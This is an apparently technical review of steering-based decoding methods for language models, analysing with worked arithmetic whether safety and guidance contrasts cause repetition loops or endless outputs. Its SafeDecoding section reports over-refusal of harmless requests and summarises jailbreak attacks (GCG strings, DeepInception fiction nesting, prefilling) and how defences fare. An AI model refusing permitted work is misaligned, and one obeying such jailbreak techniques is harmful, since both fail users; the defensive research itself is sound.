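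The results were even worse when Liu and colleagues used the base model in place of the expert, which gives the base model's logits a weight of 3 and the anti-expert's a weight of −2. Toxic continuations appeared for 19.1% of openings, perplexity rose to 52, and the share of distinct three-word runs fell to 0.73. They attributed this to a less effective contrast between the two models.

That fall in variety may reflect repetition within continuations, but the measure pools all 25 continuations of an opening, so it also falls if they become more like each other. The continuations are only 20 tokens long, which leaves little room for a loop.

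### Keeping absurd words out

Contrastive decoding subtracts a small model from a large one to improve the general quality of text. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, call the large model the expert and the small one the amateur. They used GPT-2 XL with GPT-2 Small, for example, and a 13-billion-parameter model called OPT with a version about a hundred times smaller. The method scores each token by

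score = log p_expert − log p_amateur

and searches for the text with the highest total score.

On its own, this score rewards absurd words. In one example, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but this was more than 30,000 times the small model's probability, so "NetMessage" outscored the correct continuation, "1961". The score can also penalise correct tokens. After "unic", both models give a probability of about 99% to the token that completes "unicorn", so the difference between them is almost zero and a bad continuation can score higher.

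The paper's solution is a plausibility constraint, which removes every token whose probability under the large model is less than a tenth of the most likely token's. This removes "NetMessage". In the "unicorn" case, the cutoff is about 9.9%, so only the correct token remains.

Without the constraint, perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000. The score on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. Lexical diversity still scored the maximum of 1.0, because the output was jumbled text with little repetition.

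The constraint can force the model to continue a well-established loop. If the repeated token has a probability above about 91%, all the other tokens together have less than a tenth of that, so none of them can pass the test and the subtraction cannot change the result. Li and colleagues argue that large models usually leave some probability for other words when a small model would repeat itself. That may well be true early in a loop, but the probability of a repeated sentence tends to rise with each copy. Contrastive decoding is therefore probably better at preventing loops than at ending them. DExperts' top-p rule can force the model to keep repeating in the same way.

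### Why a safety contrast may not reduce repetition

Contrastive decoding reduces repetition. Li and colleagues measured diversity by multiplying the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences. GPT-2 XL's continuations of news stories scored 0.04 with greedy decoding and 0.92 with contrastive decoding, about the same as with top-p sampling.

The method works because small models repeat themselves more than large ones. On Wikipedia text, the large model gave the tokens of repetitive passages a typical probability of about 45%, compared with 4% for human writing. But the small model gave the repetitive passages almost the same probabilities, so after subtraction these passages scored an average of only 0.21 per token, compared with 0.62 for human text.

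Subtracting one model from another to make text safer could still increase repetition, because the models are chosen for how safe they are, and the safer one may also be more repetitive. It may be a small model, or it may have been trained on only a few stock refusals.

The DExperts formula shows why this matters. Let the odds of a loop be the probability of repeating a sentence divided by the probability of doing anything else, including ending the answer. If the formula applies to that choice as it does to a single token, the new odds are

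odds = base odds × (expert odds / anti-expert odds)^α

Suppose the base model has an 80% chance of repeating its last sentence, or odds of 4 to 1. The expert has a 90% chance, or 9 to 1, and the anti-expert a 75% chance, or 3 to 1. At a steering strength of 2, the odds become 4 × (9/3)² = 36 to 1, or about 97%. If the expert and anti-expert swapped roles, the odds would be 4 × (3/9)² = 4 to 9, or about 31%. Assuming the chance stays the same after each repetition, the expected number of times the model writes the sentence is 5 without steering, 37 with the original expert and 1.4 with the roles swapped.

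For safety methods, this is an inference from the formula, and the available experiments test it only indirectly. Li and colleagues reversed contrastive decoding by favouring a smaller model and subtracting a larger one. The text scored worse on their measures of diversity and similarity to human writing, so the direction of the contrast matters, at least when the models differ in size rather than safety.

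Liu and colleagues found that a small expert need not make text more repetitive. When they steered GPT-2 Large with a GPT-2 Small expert and anti-expert, the share of distinct three-word sequences was 0.83, almost the same as with larger experts and anti-experts. That fits the formula, since two small models may be about equally repetitive, in which case their effects on repetition would cancel out. A more direct test would generate long answers with several experts that are equally safe but differ in how much they repeat, then count the loops.

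*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) describes a later replication of DExperts on GPT-2 Small, using the original authors' expert and anti-expert. The preliminary outputs were repetitive, so the researchers cut the steering strength from 2.0 to 1.5 and added a repetition penalty of 1.2.

With those settings, none of the continuations in their main test crossed the threshold for toxicity, compared with 4.2% without steering. On prompts designed to elicit subtler hate speech, 1.5% did. The replication is useful because it links repetition to a safety contrast rather than to some other kind of steering. But Surana and colleagues don't report how often the text repeated before or after the changes, and they lowered the strength and added the penalty together, so it is unclear which one helped. It is also unclear whether unsteered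 GPT-2 Small would have repeated itself almost as much.

### One model with two prompts

A contrast doesn't need a second model. ROSE, a method from Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, runs the same model twice. One run has an ordinary system prompt that asks for safe answers, and the other has a "reverse" prompt that encourages harmful ones. The method then subtracts the second set of logits from the first:

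p = softmax(z_safe − α z_reverse)

ROSE resembles DExperts without its expert, but its weights on the logits sum to 1 − α, whereas those in DExperts always sum to one. If both prompts lead to the same prediction, the DExperts weights leave it unchanged, while ROSE multiplies all the differences between logits by 1 − α. At a strength (α) of 0.5, this halves the differences, which has the same effect as doubling the temperature. At a strength of 1, every token becomes equally likely, and above 1 the order reverses, so the least likely token becomes the most likely.

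The published pseudo-code uses greedy decoding, so this flattening doesn't change which word is chosen when the prompts agree exactly and the strength is below 1. It can change the choice when they disagree a little. Suppose the safe prompt puts the right word 4 logits ahead of an odd one, which makes it about 55 times as likely, and the reverse prompt puts it 8 ahead. The two words then tie at a strength of 0.5, and the odd word scores higher at 0.9. The pseudo-code has no plausibility constraint to rule out such a word.

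Even so, ROSE did well when Zhong and colleagues tested it on chat models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. It raised the models' safety scores, as judged by ChatGPT, by up to 13.98 points. It also improved results by 5.96% on AlpacaEval, a general test of how well a model follows instructions. Widespread loops or nonsense would probably have lowered the AlpacaEval result, so these problems seem to have been uncommon at the strengths tested.

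ROSE might weaken some loops. After many copies of a sentence, the model may predict the next copy with similar confidence under both prompts, and subtracting one prediction from the other would then make the loop less certain to continue. This would help only with sampling, because greedy decoding would still choose the repeated word. The paper's experiments compare ROSE with ordinary greedy decoding, so they don't test this.

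### Attribute collapse

Text can break down suddenly as the strength increases. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Air-Decoding*, gave the name "attribute collapse" to a sharp fall in fluency once the strength passes a critical value. They studied methods that multiply each token's ordinary probability by a weight for the desired attribute, such as positive sentiment:

p(token) ∝ p_main(token) × w(token)^ω

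The weight w is the estimated probability that the text has the attribute if it continues with that token, and ω is the steering strength.

For example, after the words "The painting", a model tuned for positive text gives "good" a probability of 0.1, and a model tuned for negative text gives it 0.01. The weight of "good" is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or 0.909. For "of", the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.05, so its weight is 0.375. "Good" therefore has about 2.4 times the weight of "of", even though "The painting good" is ungrammatical.

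The strength is an exponent, so a ratio of 2.4, which may not matter much at a strength of 1, becomes about 84 at a strength of 5. Suppose that under the main model, "of" is 50 times as likely as "good" in this position. At a strength of 1, "of" is still about 21 times as likely, but at a strength of 5, "good" is more likely. The switch happens between strengths of 4 and 5, which helps explain why fluency might fall abruptly rather than gradually.

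Zhong and colleagues reduce the imbalance by replacing each probability p from the tuned models with −1 / ln p before they calculate the weights. This keeps the tokens in the same order but compresses the differences. In the same example, the weight of "good" becomes 0.667 and that of "of" becomes 0.46. At a strength of 5, steering favors "good" over "of" by a factor of about 6, so "of" would remain about eight times as likely as "good".

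In their tests on GPT-2, strong steering reliably produced the desired sentiment with or without the correction. Perplexity kept climbing without the correction but stayed stable with it.

They also counted how many of the 200 most likely tokens after steering had been in the top 200 of both the main model and the attribute weights. The share was about 10% with the correction and about 1% without it. The uncorrected method had pushed the model toward words that had the right sentiment but didn't fit the sentence.

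However, the worked example can't fully explain why the correction succeeds. For sentiment, the finished method uses strengths of 130 and 140. At 140, even the corrected weights for "good" and "of" would differ by a factor of more than 10²², far too much for the main model's preference to overcome, yet the text stayed fluent. The paper lists the reason as a question for future research.

The evidence also shows incoherence more clearly than repetition. Looping text normally has low perplexity, so a steep rise in perplexity suggests odd word choices. In the sentiment tests, an older method called GeDi had a perplexity of 170, compared with 27 for Air-Decoding, but the two had similar shares of distinct three-word runs, at 0.74 and 0.78. Zhong and colleagues do attribute their own method's slightly lower diversity to high steering strength, which concentrates probability on tokens that are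 already likely. That could encourage repetition, but the perplexity curves don't measure repetition.

### SafeDecoding and the first two tokens

*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. The researchers noticed that when a jailbreak succeeds, words that begin a refusal are often still among the model's likely next tokens. The method raises their probability by combining the main model with a safety expert, using the weighted average above.

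The expert is a copy of the original model, fine-tuned on the original's own refusals to 36 harmful questions. Each question supplied up to two refusals, so the training set had at most 72 examples. The refusals came from the model itself because public training sets often shift the first few tokens, which might make the combined method choose words that are ungrammatical or out of place.

SafeDecoding also limits the choice of tokens. It lists the most likely tokens from each model and lengthens both lists until they share at least five. It keeps only the shared tokens, which works as a kind of plausibility constraint because each must rank fairly high in both models.

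The standard strength is 3, so the method extrapolates. Suppose a jailbreak leads the main model to give "Sure" 70%, "I" 20% and "As" 10%, while the expert gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. The formula produces −1.1 for "Sure", 2.0 for "I" and 0.1 for "As". At this strength, any token's value is negative when the expert gives it less than two-thirds of the main model's probability.

*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* normalises the values so that they sum to one, but doesn't specify which method it used. Dividing by the total wouldn't help, because the total is already one and "Sure" would still have a probability of −110%. The paper mentions the softmax as one way to normalise them, which would give "I" about 84%, "As" 13% and "Sure" 4%. Another option would be to set negative values to zero. The choice of method made no difference to the main experiments, which used greedy decoding and so took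 the token with the highest value.

With sampling, the choice could matter a great deal. Suppose five tokens remain and both models give 98% to the same one and 0.5% to each of the others. The formula leaves these numbers unchanged, but applying a softmax to them would treat the probabilities as logits and cut the top token's probability to about 40%. The software would then pick one of the four unlikely tokens about 60% of the time, even though the two models agree perfectly.

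SafeDecoding was very effective in most of the tests. On Vicuna-7B, it cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds a computer-optimised string of characters to the prompt, from 100% to 4%. It cut the rate for DeepInception, which hides the request inside layers of fiction, from 100% to zero. These rates were measured by searching the responses for refusal phrases, but GPT-4's ratings of harm also fell sharply. The method did worse on Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safeguards, and against which DeepInception still succeeded every time.

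SafeDecoding lowered the quality of ordinary answers only slightly. On MT-Bench, which rates answers to varied instructions from 1 to 10, Vicuna's score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama-2's from 6.38 to 6.07. The expert model on its own scored only 3.46, partly because it refused harmless requests. SafeDecoding avoids most of that loss in quality because it steers only the first two tokens, and the main model generates the rest alone.

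Xu and colleagues give two reasons for stopping after two tokens. Steering every token could make the model overly cautious, and running both models throughout would be slow. They don't mention loops. They also found that steering more than two tokens added little protection, but that test measured safety, not text quality. SafeDecoding is therefore not evidence that steering every token causes repetition, though stopping after two tokens does remove the later steering that might have sustained a loop.

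When the steering stops early, the model can begin by refusing and then comply, as it did in 31 of 250 answers (about 12%). The method also depends on shallow alignment, meaning that a model's first few words tend to determine whether it refuses. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the answer and the model continues it. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* tested this attack on Vicuna with 20 prefilled harmful tokens and found that it succeeded 68.79% of the time both with and without SafeDecoding.

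Steering only the beginning of an answer can also affect responses to harmless questions. In the same paper, SafeDecoding raised Llama-2-7B's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive questions from 20% to 28%, as measured by an automated judge. A search for refusal phrases showed a larger rise, from 27% to 66%. The gap suggests that the model often used a refusal phrase but went on to help.

### A small expert over a large model

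SafeDecoding needs an expert as large as the main model, and fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of compute. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* uses a much smaller expert. The researchers trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to return to refusing even after a harmful answer has begun. They used it to steer Llama-2-13B, which is about twelve times larger.

The first attempt simply put the small model, TinyLlama, into SafeDecoding's formula. A low strength gave too little protection against prefilling attacks, and a higher strength badly damaged performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. TinyLlama itself does very poorly on these problems, and the combined model picked up this weakness along with the effects of TinyLlama's safety training.

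The GSM8K score measures how many words the answer shares with a reference solution. A low score could come from a wrong calculation, an unnecessary refusal, a loop or nonsense. The result supports the idea that a small expert can make a large model worse, but doesn't show that the expert made it more repetitive.

The method addresses this by changing the strength during the answer. The small model drafts several tokens, and the method checks how many the combined distribution would also choose. It reviews this agreement rate every few tokens. High agreement suggests a harmless request, so the method uses a low strength of 0.3 and considers mainly tokens that both models rank highly. If the main model's top choices aren't among those tokens, it uses the main model's list instead. Low agreement suggests that the main model is complying while the small model is refusing, so the method raises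 the strength to 0.8 and allows the top tokens from either model.

With 20 harmful tokens already in place, attacks on Llama-2-13B succeeded 5% of the time with the defence and 32% without it. General ratings of helpfulness and clarity hardly changed, but the GSM8K score fell from 32.3 to 26.5. Both strengths are below 1, so this loss occurred without overshooting. Interpolation keeps each probability between the two models' values, but this does little to protect performance when one of the models is bad at the task.

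Large models don't always lose more performance. On Vicuna-7B, the method lowered the GSM8K score only from 24.6 to 22.4, while SafeDecoding, which uses an expert the same size as the main model and steers only the first few tokens, lowered it to 15.5. An expert's size alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it will hurt performance.

*SecDecoding*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, compares a small base model with a safety-tuned version of it and uses the difference between their predictions as a safety signal for each token. Because the two models differ only in safety training, weaknesses they share should largely cancel out. The signal would still carry over any tendency to repeat that the safety training introduced.

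## What the guidance scale does to probabilities

ROSE closely resembles classifier-free guidance, an older method from image generation. Classifier-free guidance runs one model at each step with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. The guidance scale sets how much the difference is exaggerated. The arithmetic shows when strong guidance reinforces a repetitive loop and when it has no effect on one.

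### The formula

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted the method to text. For each possible next token, they calculate

log p = log p_without + γ (log p_with − log p_without)

Here p_with is the token's probability given the prompt and the text so far, p_without is its probability given only the text so far, and γ is the guidance scale. The software then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

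At a scale of 0, the prompt has no effect. At 1, the formula gives the model's ordinary prediction, and above 1 it exaggerates the prompt's effect. Suppose the prompt asks for a polite answer and raises the probability of "please" from 10% to 20%. Because the prompt doubles the probability, each extra unit of scale doubles it again. Before rescaling, "please" scores 0.2 at a scale of 1, 0.4 at 2 and 0.8 at 3.

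The weights on the two predictions (γ and 1 − γ) sum to one, as in DExperts, so guidance changes nothing where the predictions are the same.

The second run can also use a different prompt instead of no prompt. To steer toward safety, the first run might include a system prompt with safety rules and the second might leave them out.

### High scales in practice

Sanchez and colleagues ran most of their tests at a modest scale of 1.5, where guidance often helped. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, guidance raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 73.6% to 81.3%.

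On a set of 164 programming tasks, the share that a small coding model solved at the first attempt rose from 11.0% without guidance to 11.8% at a scale of 1.1, but fell to 8.6% at a scale of 2. With 100 attempts per task, it solved 22.0% without guidance and 17.6% at a scale of 2. With guidance, the model never solved some tasks that it had occasionally solved without it, which suggests that guidance made its attempts less varied.

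Large guidance scales also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems, but few answers lacked a final result in a valid format. An answer stuck in a loop would rarely reach a final result, so most of the errors probably came from faulty reasoning rather than endless repetition.

In a test of a chat model at a guidance scale of 3, human raters judged that the guided answer followed the system prompt better in 75% of comparisons. At scales of 4 and above, the answers became less relevant to the user's question. These results come from older models, and none of the tests counted loops.

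Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied guidance to system prompts and added the plausibility constraint from contrastive decoding, with the same cutoff of one tenth. One of their tests uses examples of unrelated tasks to distract the model from its system prompt. Llama-3.1-8B passed 63.3% of these cases without guidance and 78.8% at a scale of 1.6. At a scale of 2, the highest in the main results, it passed 76.8%, a drop within the margin of error.

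The constraint itself improved results only modestly. Guidance also did little for a version of the model that the researchers had trained to follow system prompts more closely. Mu and colleagues measured whether answers obeyed the rules, so their results don't show whether the constraint prevents repetition.

Guidance works differently in diffusion language models, which start from noise and refine a whole passage at once instead of adding one token at a time. Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, trained one to paraphrase questions. As the guidance scale rose above 1, quality improved a little and then fell, and diversity dropped. That resembles the pattern in ordinary models, but a diffusion model doesn't have to continue from words it has already fixed.

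Repetition in these models can also arise because each round of refinement reuses the previous round's estimate, according to *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Correcting that feedback cut the rate of repeated four-word sequences from 7.28% to 4.48%.

### When guidance strengthens a loop

In a model that writes one token at a time, the effect on a loop depends on how the two predictions differ. The odds formula for DExperts carries over, with the run without the prompt as both the base model and the anti-expert. The new odds of repeating a sentence are

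odds = odds without the prompt × (odds with the prompt / odds without the prompt)^γ

Suppose the odds that the model repeats a sentence are 3 to 1 with the prompt and 1 to 1 without it. Guidance scales of 1, 2 and 3 then give odds of 3, 9 and 27 to 1. If the odds stay the same after every pass through the sentence, the expected number of passes is the odds plus one, or 4, 10 and 28 at these scales.

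Now suppose the odds are 3 to 1 both with and without the prompt. The ratio in the formula is then 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1. So the odds stay at 3 to 1, and the model writes the sentence 4 times on average at every scale.

The table compares these cases with two others. The last column shows the effect of halving the temperature without any guidance.

| Odds of repeating with the prompt | Odds without the prompt | Passes at scale 1 | Passes at scale 2 | Passes at scale 3 | Passes at half the temperature |
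|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 4 | 10 | 28 | 10 |
| 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 8 | 1.5 | 3 | 9 | 1.25 |

Guidance therefore strengthens a loop only if the prompt makes repeating more likely, and weakens it if the prompt makes repeating less likely, as in the third row.

A difference of one percentage point can make a loop about four times as long. If the chance of repeating is 99% with the prompt and 98% without it, the odds of repeating are 99 to 1 and 49 to 1. A guidance scale of 3 makes the odds about 404 to 1, which raises the expected number of passes from 100 to about 405.

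Measurements on image models show that guidance can reduce repetition. In *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three models that build a picture one visual token at a time, much as a language model builds a sentence. With greedy decoding and no guidance, a request for a bowl of oranges produced an image of nearly a single colour, because the model kept repeating earlier tokens.

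The predictions with and without the prompt both ranked repetition highest. The difference between them contained most of the information about texture, so amplifying that difference brought back the detail. When the researchers generated images from the difference alone, which is what guidance approaches as the scale becomes extremely high, the textures became too complex.

This fits the third row of the table better than the second. If the two predictions had given repetition the same odds, guidance would have left those odds unchanged. The prompt presumably made repetition slightly less likely, because a bowl of oranges needs more than one colour.

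Zhou and colleagues also proved, for a simplified network, that even a well-trained model can learn this shared tendency from images with large areas of nearly uniform colour.

A safety prompt could have either effect. Rules that call for refusals may make another refusal sentence more likely, as in the first row. But, as with ROSE, the two predictions may become more alike as copies of a refusal accumulate. Researchers could test this by measuring the odds of another refusal with and without the safety prompt after one, two and ten copies.

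### How guidance differs from a lower temperature

Halving the temperature squares the odds between any two tokens. A guidance scale of 2 has the same effect in the first row of the table, because the prediction without the prompt gives even odds there and so has no influence.

In the other rows, the two methods give different results. A lower temperature strengthens whichever option is already more likely, so it turns odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1 regardless of what the model would predict without the prompt. In the fourth row, repeating is the less likely option, so a lower temperature makes it rarer, but guidance makes it more common because its odds are 1 to 2 with the prompt and only 1 to 8 without it. A high guidance scale can therefore create a loop that the ordinary model would usually have avoided.

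Sanchez and colleagues found signs of both effects in Falcon-7B, an open language model. Guidance lowered the average entropy of the next-token distribution from 5.4 to 4.7, meaning that the probability was less widely spread across tokens. Guidance also changed the order of the most likely tokens, whereas lowering the temperature would reduce entropy without changing that order.

There is good evidence that low temperatures encourage loops in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested several of these models on competition mathematics and counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained on, looped in 4%.

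Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the smaller model still wrote much longer responses than its teacher. Pipis and colleagues conclude that randomness helps a model escape loops without correcting the learning errors that cause them.

One of their explanations also shows a weakness in the table. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of restating a fact and a 70% chance of making progress, but it can't identify the right next step among five candidates, so it gives each one 14%. Restating the fact is then the most likely single option, so greedy decoding will choose it every time.

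Temperature acts on each token separately, so at a third of the normal temperature, the chance of restating the fact rises from 30% to about 66%. A guidance scale of 3 has the same effect if all six options are equally likely without the prompt. Applying the table to the combined odds of 3 to 7 would wrongly suggest that a lower temperature makes repeating less likely.

Refusals might be vulnerable for the same reason. A model may have one stock apology but many ways to continue after it, so the same apology could become the most likely next sentence even when the model would usually move on. None of these experiments tested this.

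### Good tokens can lead to poor answers

Guidance can also go wrong because it works one token at a time. Sanchez and colleagues began with a formula for whole texts, which scores each possible text by

score = P_with(text)^γ / P_without(text)^(γ − 1)

The intended distribution gives every text a probability proportional to this score. The practical method splits the formula into one factor per token. The split is sound, but at every step the software must also divide by a normalising constant, the sum of the scores of all possible next tokens. That constant depends on the text so far, and dividing by it discards information about which beginnings lead to good continuations.

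*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves this for sharpening, which raises probabilities to a power to favour likely text. Sharpening each token gives the same distribution as sharpening whole texts only if the product of the normalizing constants is the same for every text, which is almost never true for a real model. The same algebra applies to guidance.

In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), sharpening whole answers with a power of 2 gives 21.3% of the probability to answers that begin with a token whose continuation is uncertain. Halving the temperature gives those answers 30.8%, an error of 9.5 percentage points.

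To reproduce these figures, suppose an answer begins with "Perhaps" 40% of the time and "Boil" 60% of the time. Two endings are equally likely after "Perhaps". After "Boil", one ending has a probability of 90% and the other 10%. The four complete answers therefore have probabilities of 20%, 20%, 54% and 6%.

Squaring those four numbers and rescaling them gives the two "Perhaps" answers 21.3% in total. A lower temperature squares only the 40% and 60% when choosing the first word, which gives "Perhaps" 30.8%. The first word is already fixed when the second is chosen, so the fact that neither ending is very likely can't reduce the chance of "Perhaps". *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which a low temperature favours tokens with several mediocre continuations, while sharpening whole texts favours tokens with a few very likely ones.

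Combining two prompts causes a similar problem. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", then multiplied the two sets of probabilities to find people who fit both descriptions.

Token-by-token multiplication gave too much weight to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." The word "a" is a plausible next word after both of the openings being combined, so it scored well at the first step even though it led to a generic answer. Across 200 completions, scores from multiplying the probabilities of whole completions had a correlation of 0.958 with the completions' probabilities after the opening "My favorite physicist and author is". Multiplying token by token gave a correlation of 0.090, which was not statistically significant.

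Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the error of the token-by-token method by generating several candidate answers at once. After each token, the software updates every candidate's weight to correct for that error. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, it copies those with high weights and drops others. With enough candidates, the results approach the intended distribution.

When Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) was asked to sort words alphabetically, multiplying the probabilities from two prompts token by token scored 26.2%, no better than the better prompt alone. Sequential Monte Carlo with ten candidates scored 28.5%, a small gain with slightly overlapping margins of error. On another task with Llama-3.1-8B, sequential Monte Carlo took 4.6 seconds per answer, compared with 1.9 seconds for the token-by-token method and 0.3 seconds for the model alone.

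Chan and colleagues tested products and averages with positive weights, whereas guidance with a scale above 1 gives one prediction a negative weight. They also measured accuracy rather than repetition. Their work shows that combining predictions token by token can distort the result, but not that this distortion causes loops.

### Would a more accurate sampler stop the loops?

The loop example suggests that whether loops get shorter or longer depends on whether the method adjusts the probabilities of whole texts or of single tokens. Suppose the chance of repeating a sentence is always 75%, so each extra pass multiplies a text's probability by 0.75. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts changes that factor to about 0.56, which makes long loops rarer and reduces the expected number of passes from 4 to 2.3. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities at each token and rescales them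 to sum to 1. This raises the chance of each repetition to 90% and the expected number of passes to 10.

In other cases, the guidance formula itself favours the loop. Suppose the chance of repeating is 75% with the prompt and 50% without it, as in the first row of the table. At a scale of 2, each extra pass multiplies the score of the whole text by 0.75² / 0.5, or 1.125, so longer loops score higher and only the length limit stops them. Token-by-token guidance would be milder, with an average of 10 passes, so a sampler that followed the formula more accurately would make the text worse.

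More accurate sampling is also hard. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that choosing even one token correctly requires information about what could follow every candidate. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that existing methods, including sequential Monte Carlo, fail to sample accurately from the sharpened distribution over whole texts with a realistic amount of compute.

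### Limiting or varying the strength

Limiting how far the token probabilities at each step can move from those of a trusted model takes less compute. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted books. Its "safe" model learned only from public-domain and openly licensed text, so "safe" here refers to copyright, not harmful content.

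At each step, the method finds the combined distribution closest to the powerful model's that stays within a fixed divergence of the safe model's. The divergence is the average log ratio of a token's combined probability to its probability under the safe model, with tokens drawn from the combined distribution. The solution is a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Both weights are non-negative, so the method interpolates between the two models and never extrapolates beyond either.

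The divergences at each step add up, so the whole text is guaranteed, on average, not to diverge from the safe model by more than the total budget. The software saves any unused budget for later tokens. It also starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks like a passage the powerful model has memorised.

He and colleagues paired Llama-3.1-70B with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters. Among settings that removed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models, their method's best scores were 0.53 out of 1 for factual accuracy and 4.02 out of 5 for fluency. The safe model alone scored 0.09 and 3.0, and the strongest competing method scored 0.44 and 3.77. Their method made generation about 1.1 times slower. Saving unused budget worked better than a fixed limit for each token.

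The guarantee limits the distance from the safe model, so it can't prevent loops if the safe model is itself repetitive, as it is in one example from the paper. Suppose the safe model gives a repeated token a probability of 95%, and the budget for that step is 0.1, the lowest rate that He et al. tested. The combined model must then give that token a probability of at least about 83%, however strongly the powerful model favours another token. A smaller budget would keep the probability closer to 95%.

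Another approach changes the strength according to how certain the predictions are. Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, steer a chatbot toward an emotion, such as happiness, or a type of reply, such as a question. Like Air-Decoding, the method multiplies each token's probability by a weight for the desired attribute, which here comes from a classifier. Before multiplying, it raises each of the two numbers to a power that includes the factor

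α = 1 + 1 / (1 + entropy)

The factor is 2 when the entropy is zero and approaches 1 as the entropy grows, so the more certain prediction gets more weight. This is meant to let the language model's prediction dominate where grammar requires a particular word, and to steer harder where many words would fit.

With a chat model of 176 million parameters, this raised the share of replies with the desired attribute by 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points compared with a fixed strength. Grammar scores and the share of distinct word pairs hardly changed. With Llama-2-7B, the gain was only 0.23 points. The replies were at most 128 tokens long, and Shin and colleagues didn't count loops.

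Their rule could make an established loop harder to leave. There, the language model's entropy is close to zero, so its factor is close to 2. Before the classifier has any effect, a factor of 2 would raise a repeated word's probability from 90% to nearly 99%. Low entropy can mean either that grammar requires a particular word or that the model is repeating itself, and the formula treats both cases the same way.

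## Why a steered answer may never end

A model can leave a loop by writing something different or by ending the answer. Ending requires a single token, the end-of-sequence token, which usually has a substantial probability only where the text could plausibly finish, such as after a full stop. If steering or the decoding rule prevents the model from choosing that token at those points, the answer continues until the software cuts it off.

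### When the model would stop but the software doesn't

*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) calls a model consistent if it has zero probability of generating an infinitely long text. A decoding rule is consistent with respect to that model if that probability remains zero when the rule picks the tokens.

Most language models meet the first condition. Their internal numbers have a limited range, so the probability of the end-of-sequence token can't fall below some fixed positive value, ξ. The chance that the text is still going after t tokens is then at most

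(1 − ξ)ᵗ

which approaches zero as t grows. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) proves that models based on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, always stop eventually in this sense.

A text that eventually ends can still be very long. If ξ is one in a million, the average text could be as long as a million tokens. The same reasoning applies to steering that subtracts a fixed amount from the end token's logit. If the software sampled from the full distribution, the model would still stop eventually, but perhaps far beyond any practical length limit.

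Decoding rules that discard unlikely tokens can remove even this guarantee. Welleck and colleagues proved that there is a consistent model that generates text forever, with probability 1, under any rule that always discards at least the lowest-ranked token. They constructed a small network in which the end token always has a negative logit and every other token a positive one. The end token therefore ranks last at every step, so greedy decoding, beam search, and top-k and top-p sampling never select it.

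The theorem shows only that such a model can exist, so the researchers also tested trained models. Two small networks of an older type, called recurrent networks, continued Wikipedia sentences for up to 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training text. Sampling from the full distribution always produced an ending. Greedy decoding failed to stop in 12.35% of cases with one network and 1.53% with the other. It failed in 37.91% of cases with a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia, but the limit in that test was 500 tokens, so some of those texts might have ended later.

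One remedy is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step, however low it ranks. With top-p sampling at p = 0.2, this reduced failures from 0.13% to 0.01% in one recurrent network, but only from 0.06% to 0.04% in the other. Welleck and colleagues attribute the remaining cases to the finite limit. They also note that the text can still fall into a repetitive cycle before it ends.

### Making an ending more likely over time

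Greedy decoding ends the text only when the end token ranks first, so keeping that token available isn't enough. Welleck and colleagues therefore also designed a self-terminating model, in which the probability of ending can only rise as the text gets longer. It eliminated endless outputs in GPT-2 but raised perplexity on real text from 20.92 to 27.25.

Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, argue that a probability that only rises is a poor fit for language. Their example is a pair of sentences, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." An ending is plausible after "boy", but once the text has continued with a comma, the probability of ending should drop sharply. Their model allows such drops and sets only a rising minimum:

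end probability = s + (1 − s)(1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ)

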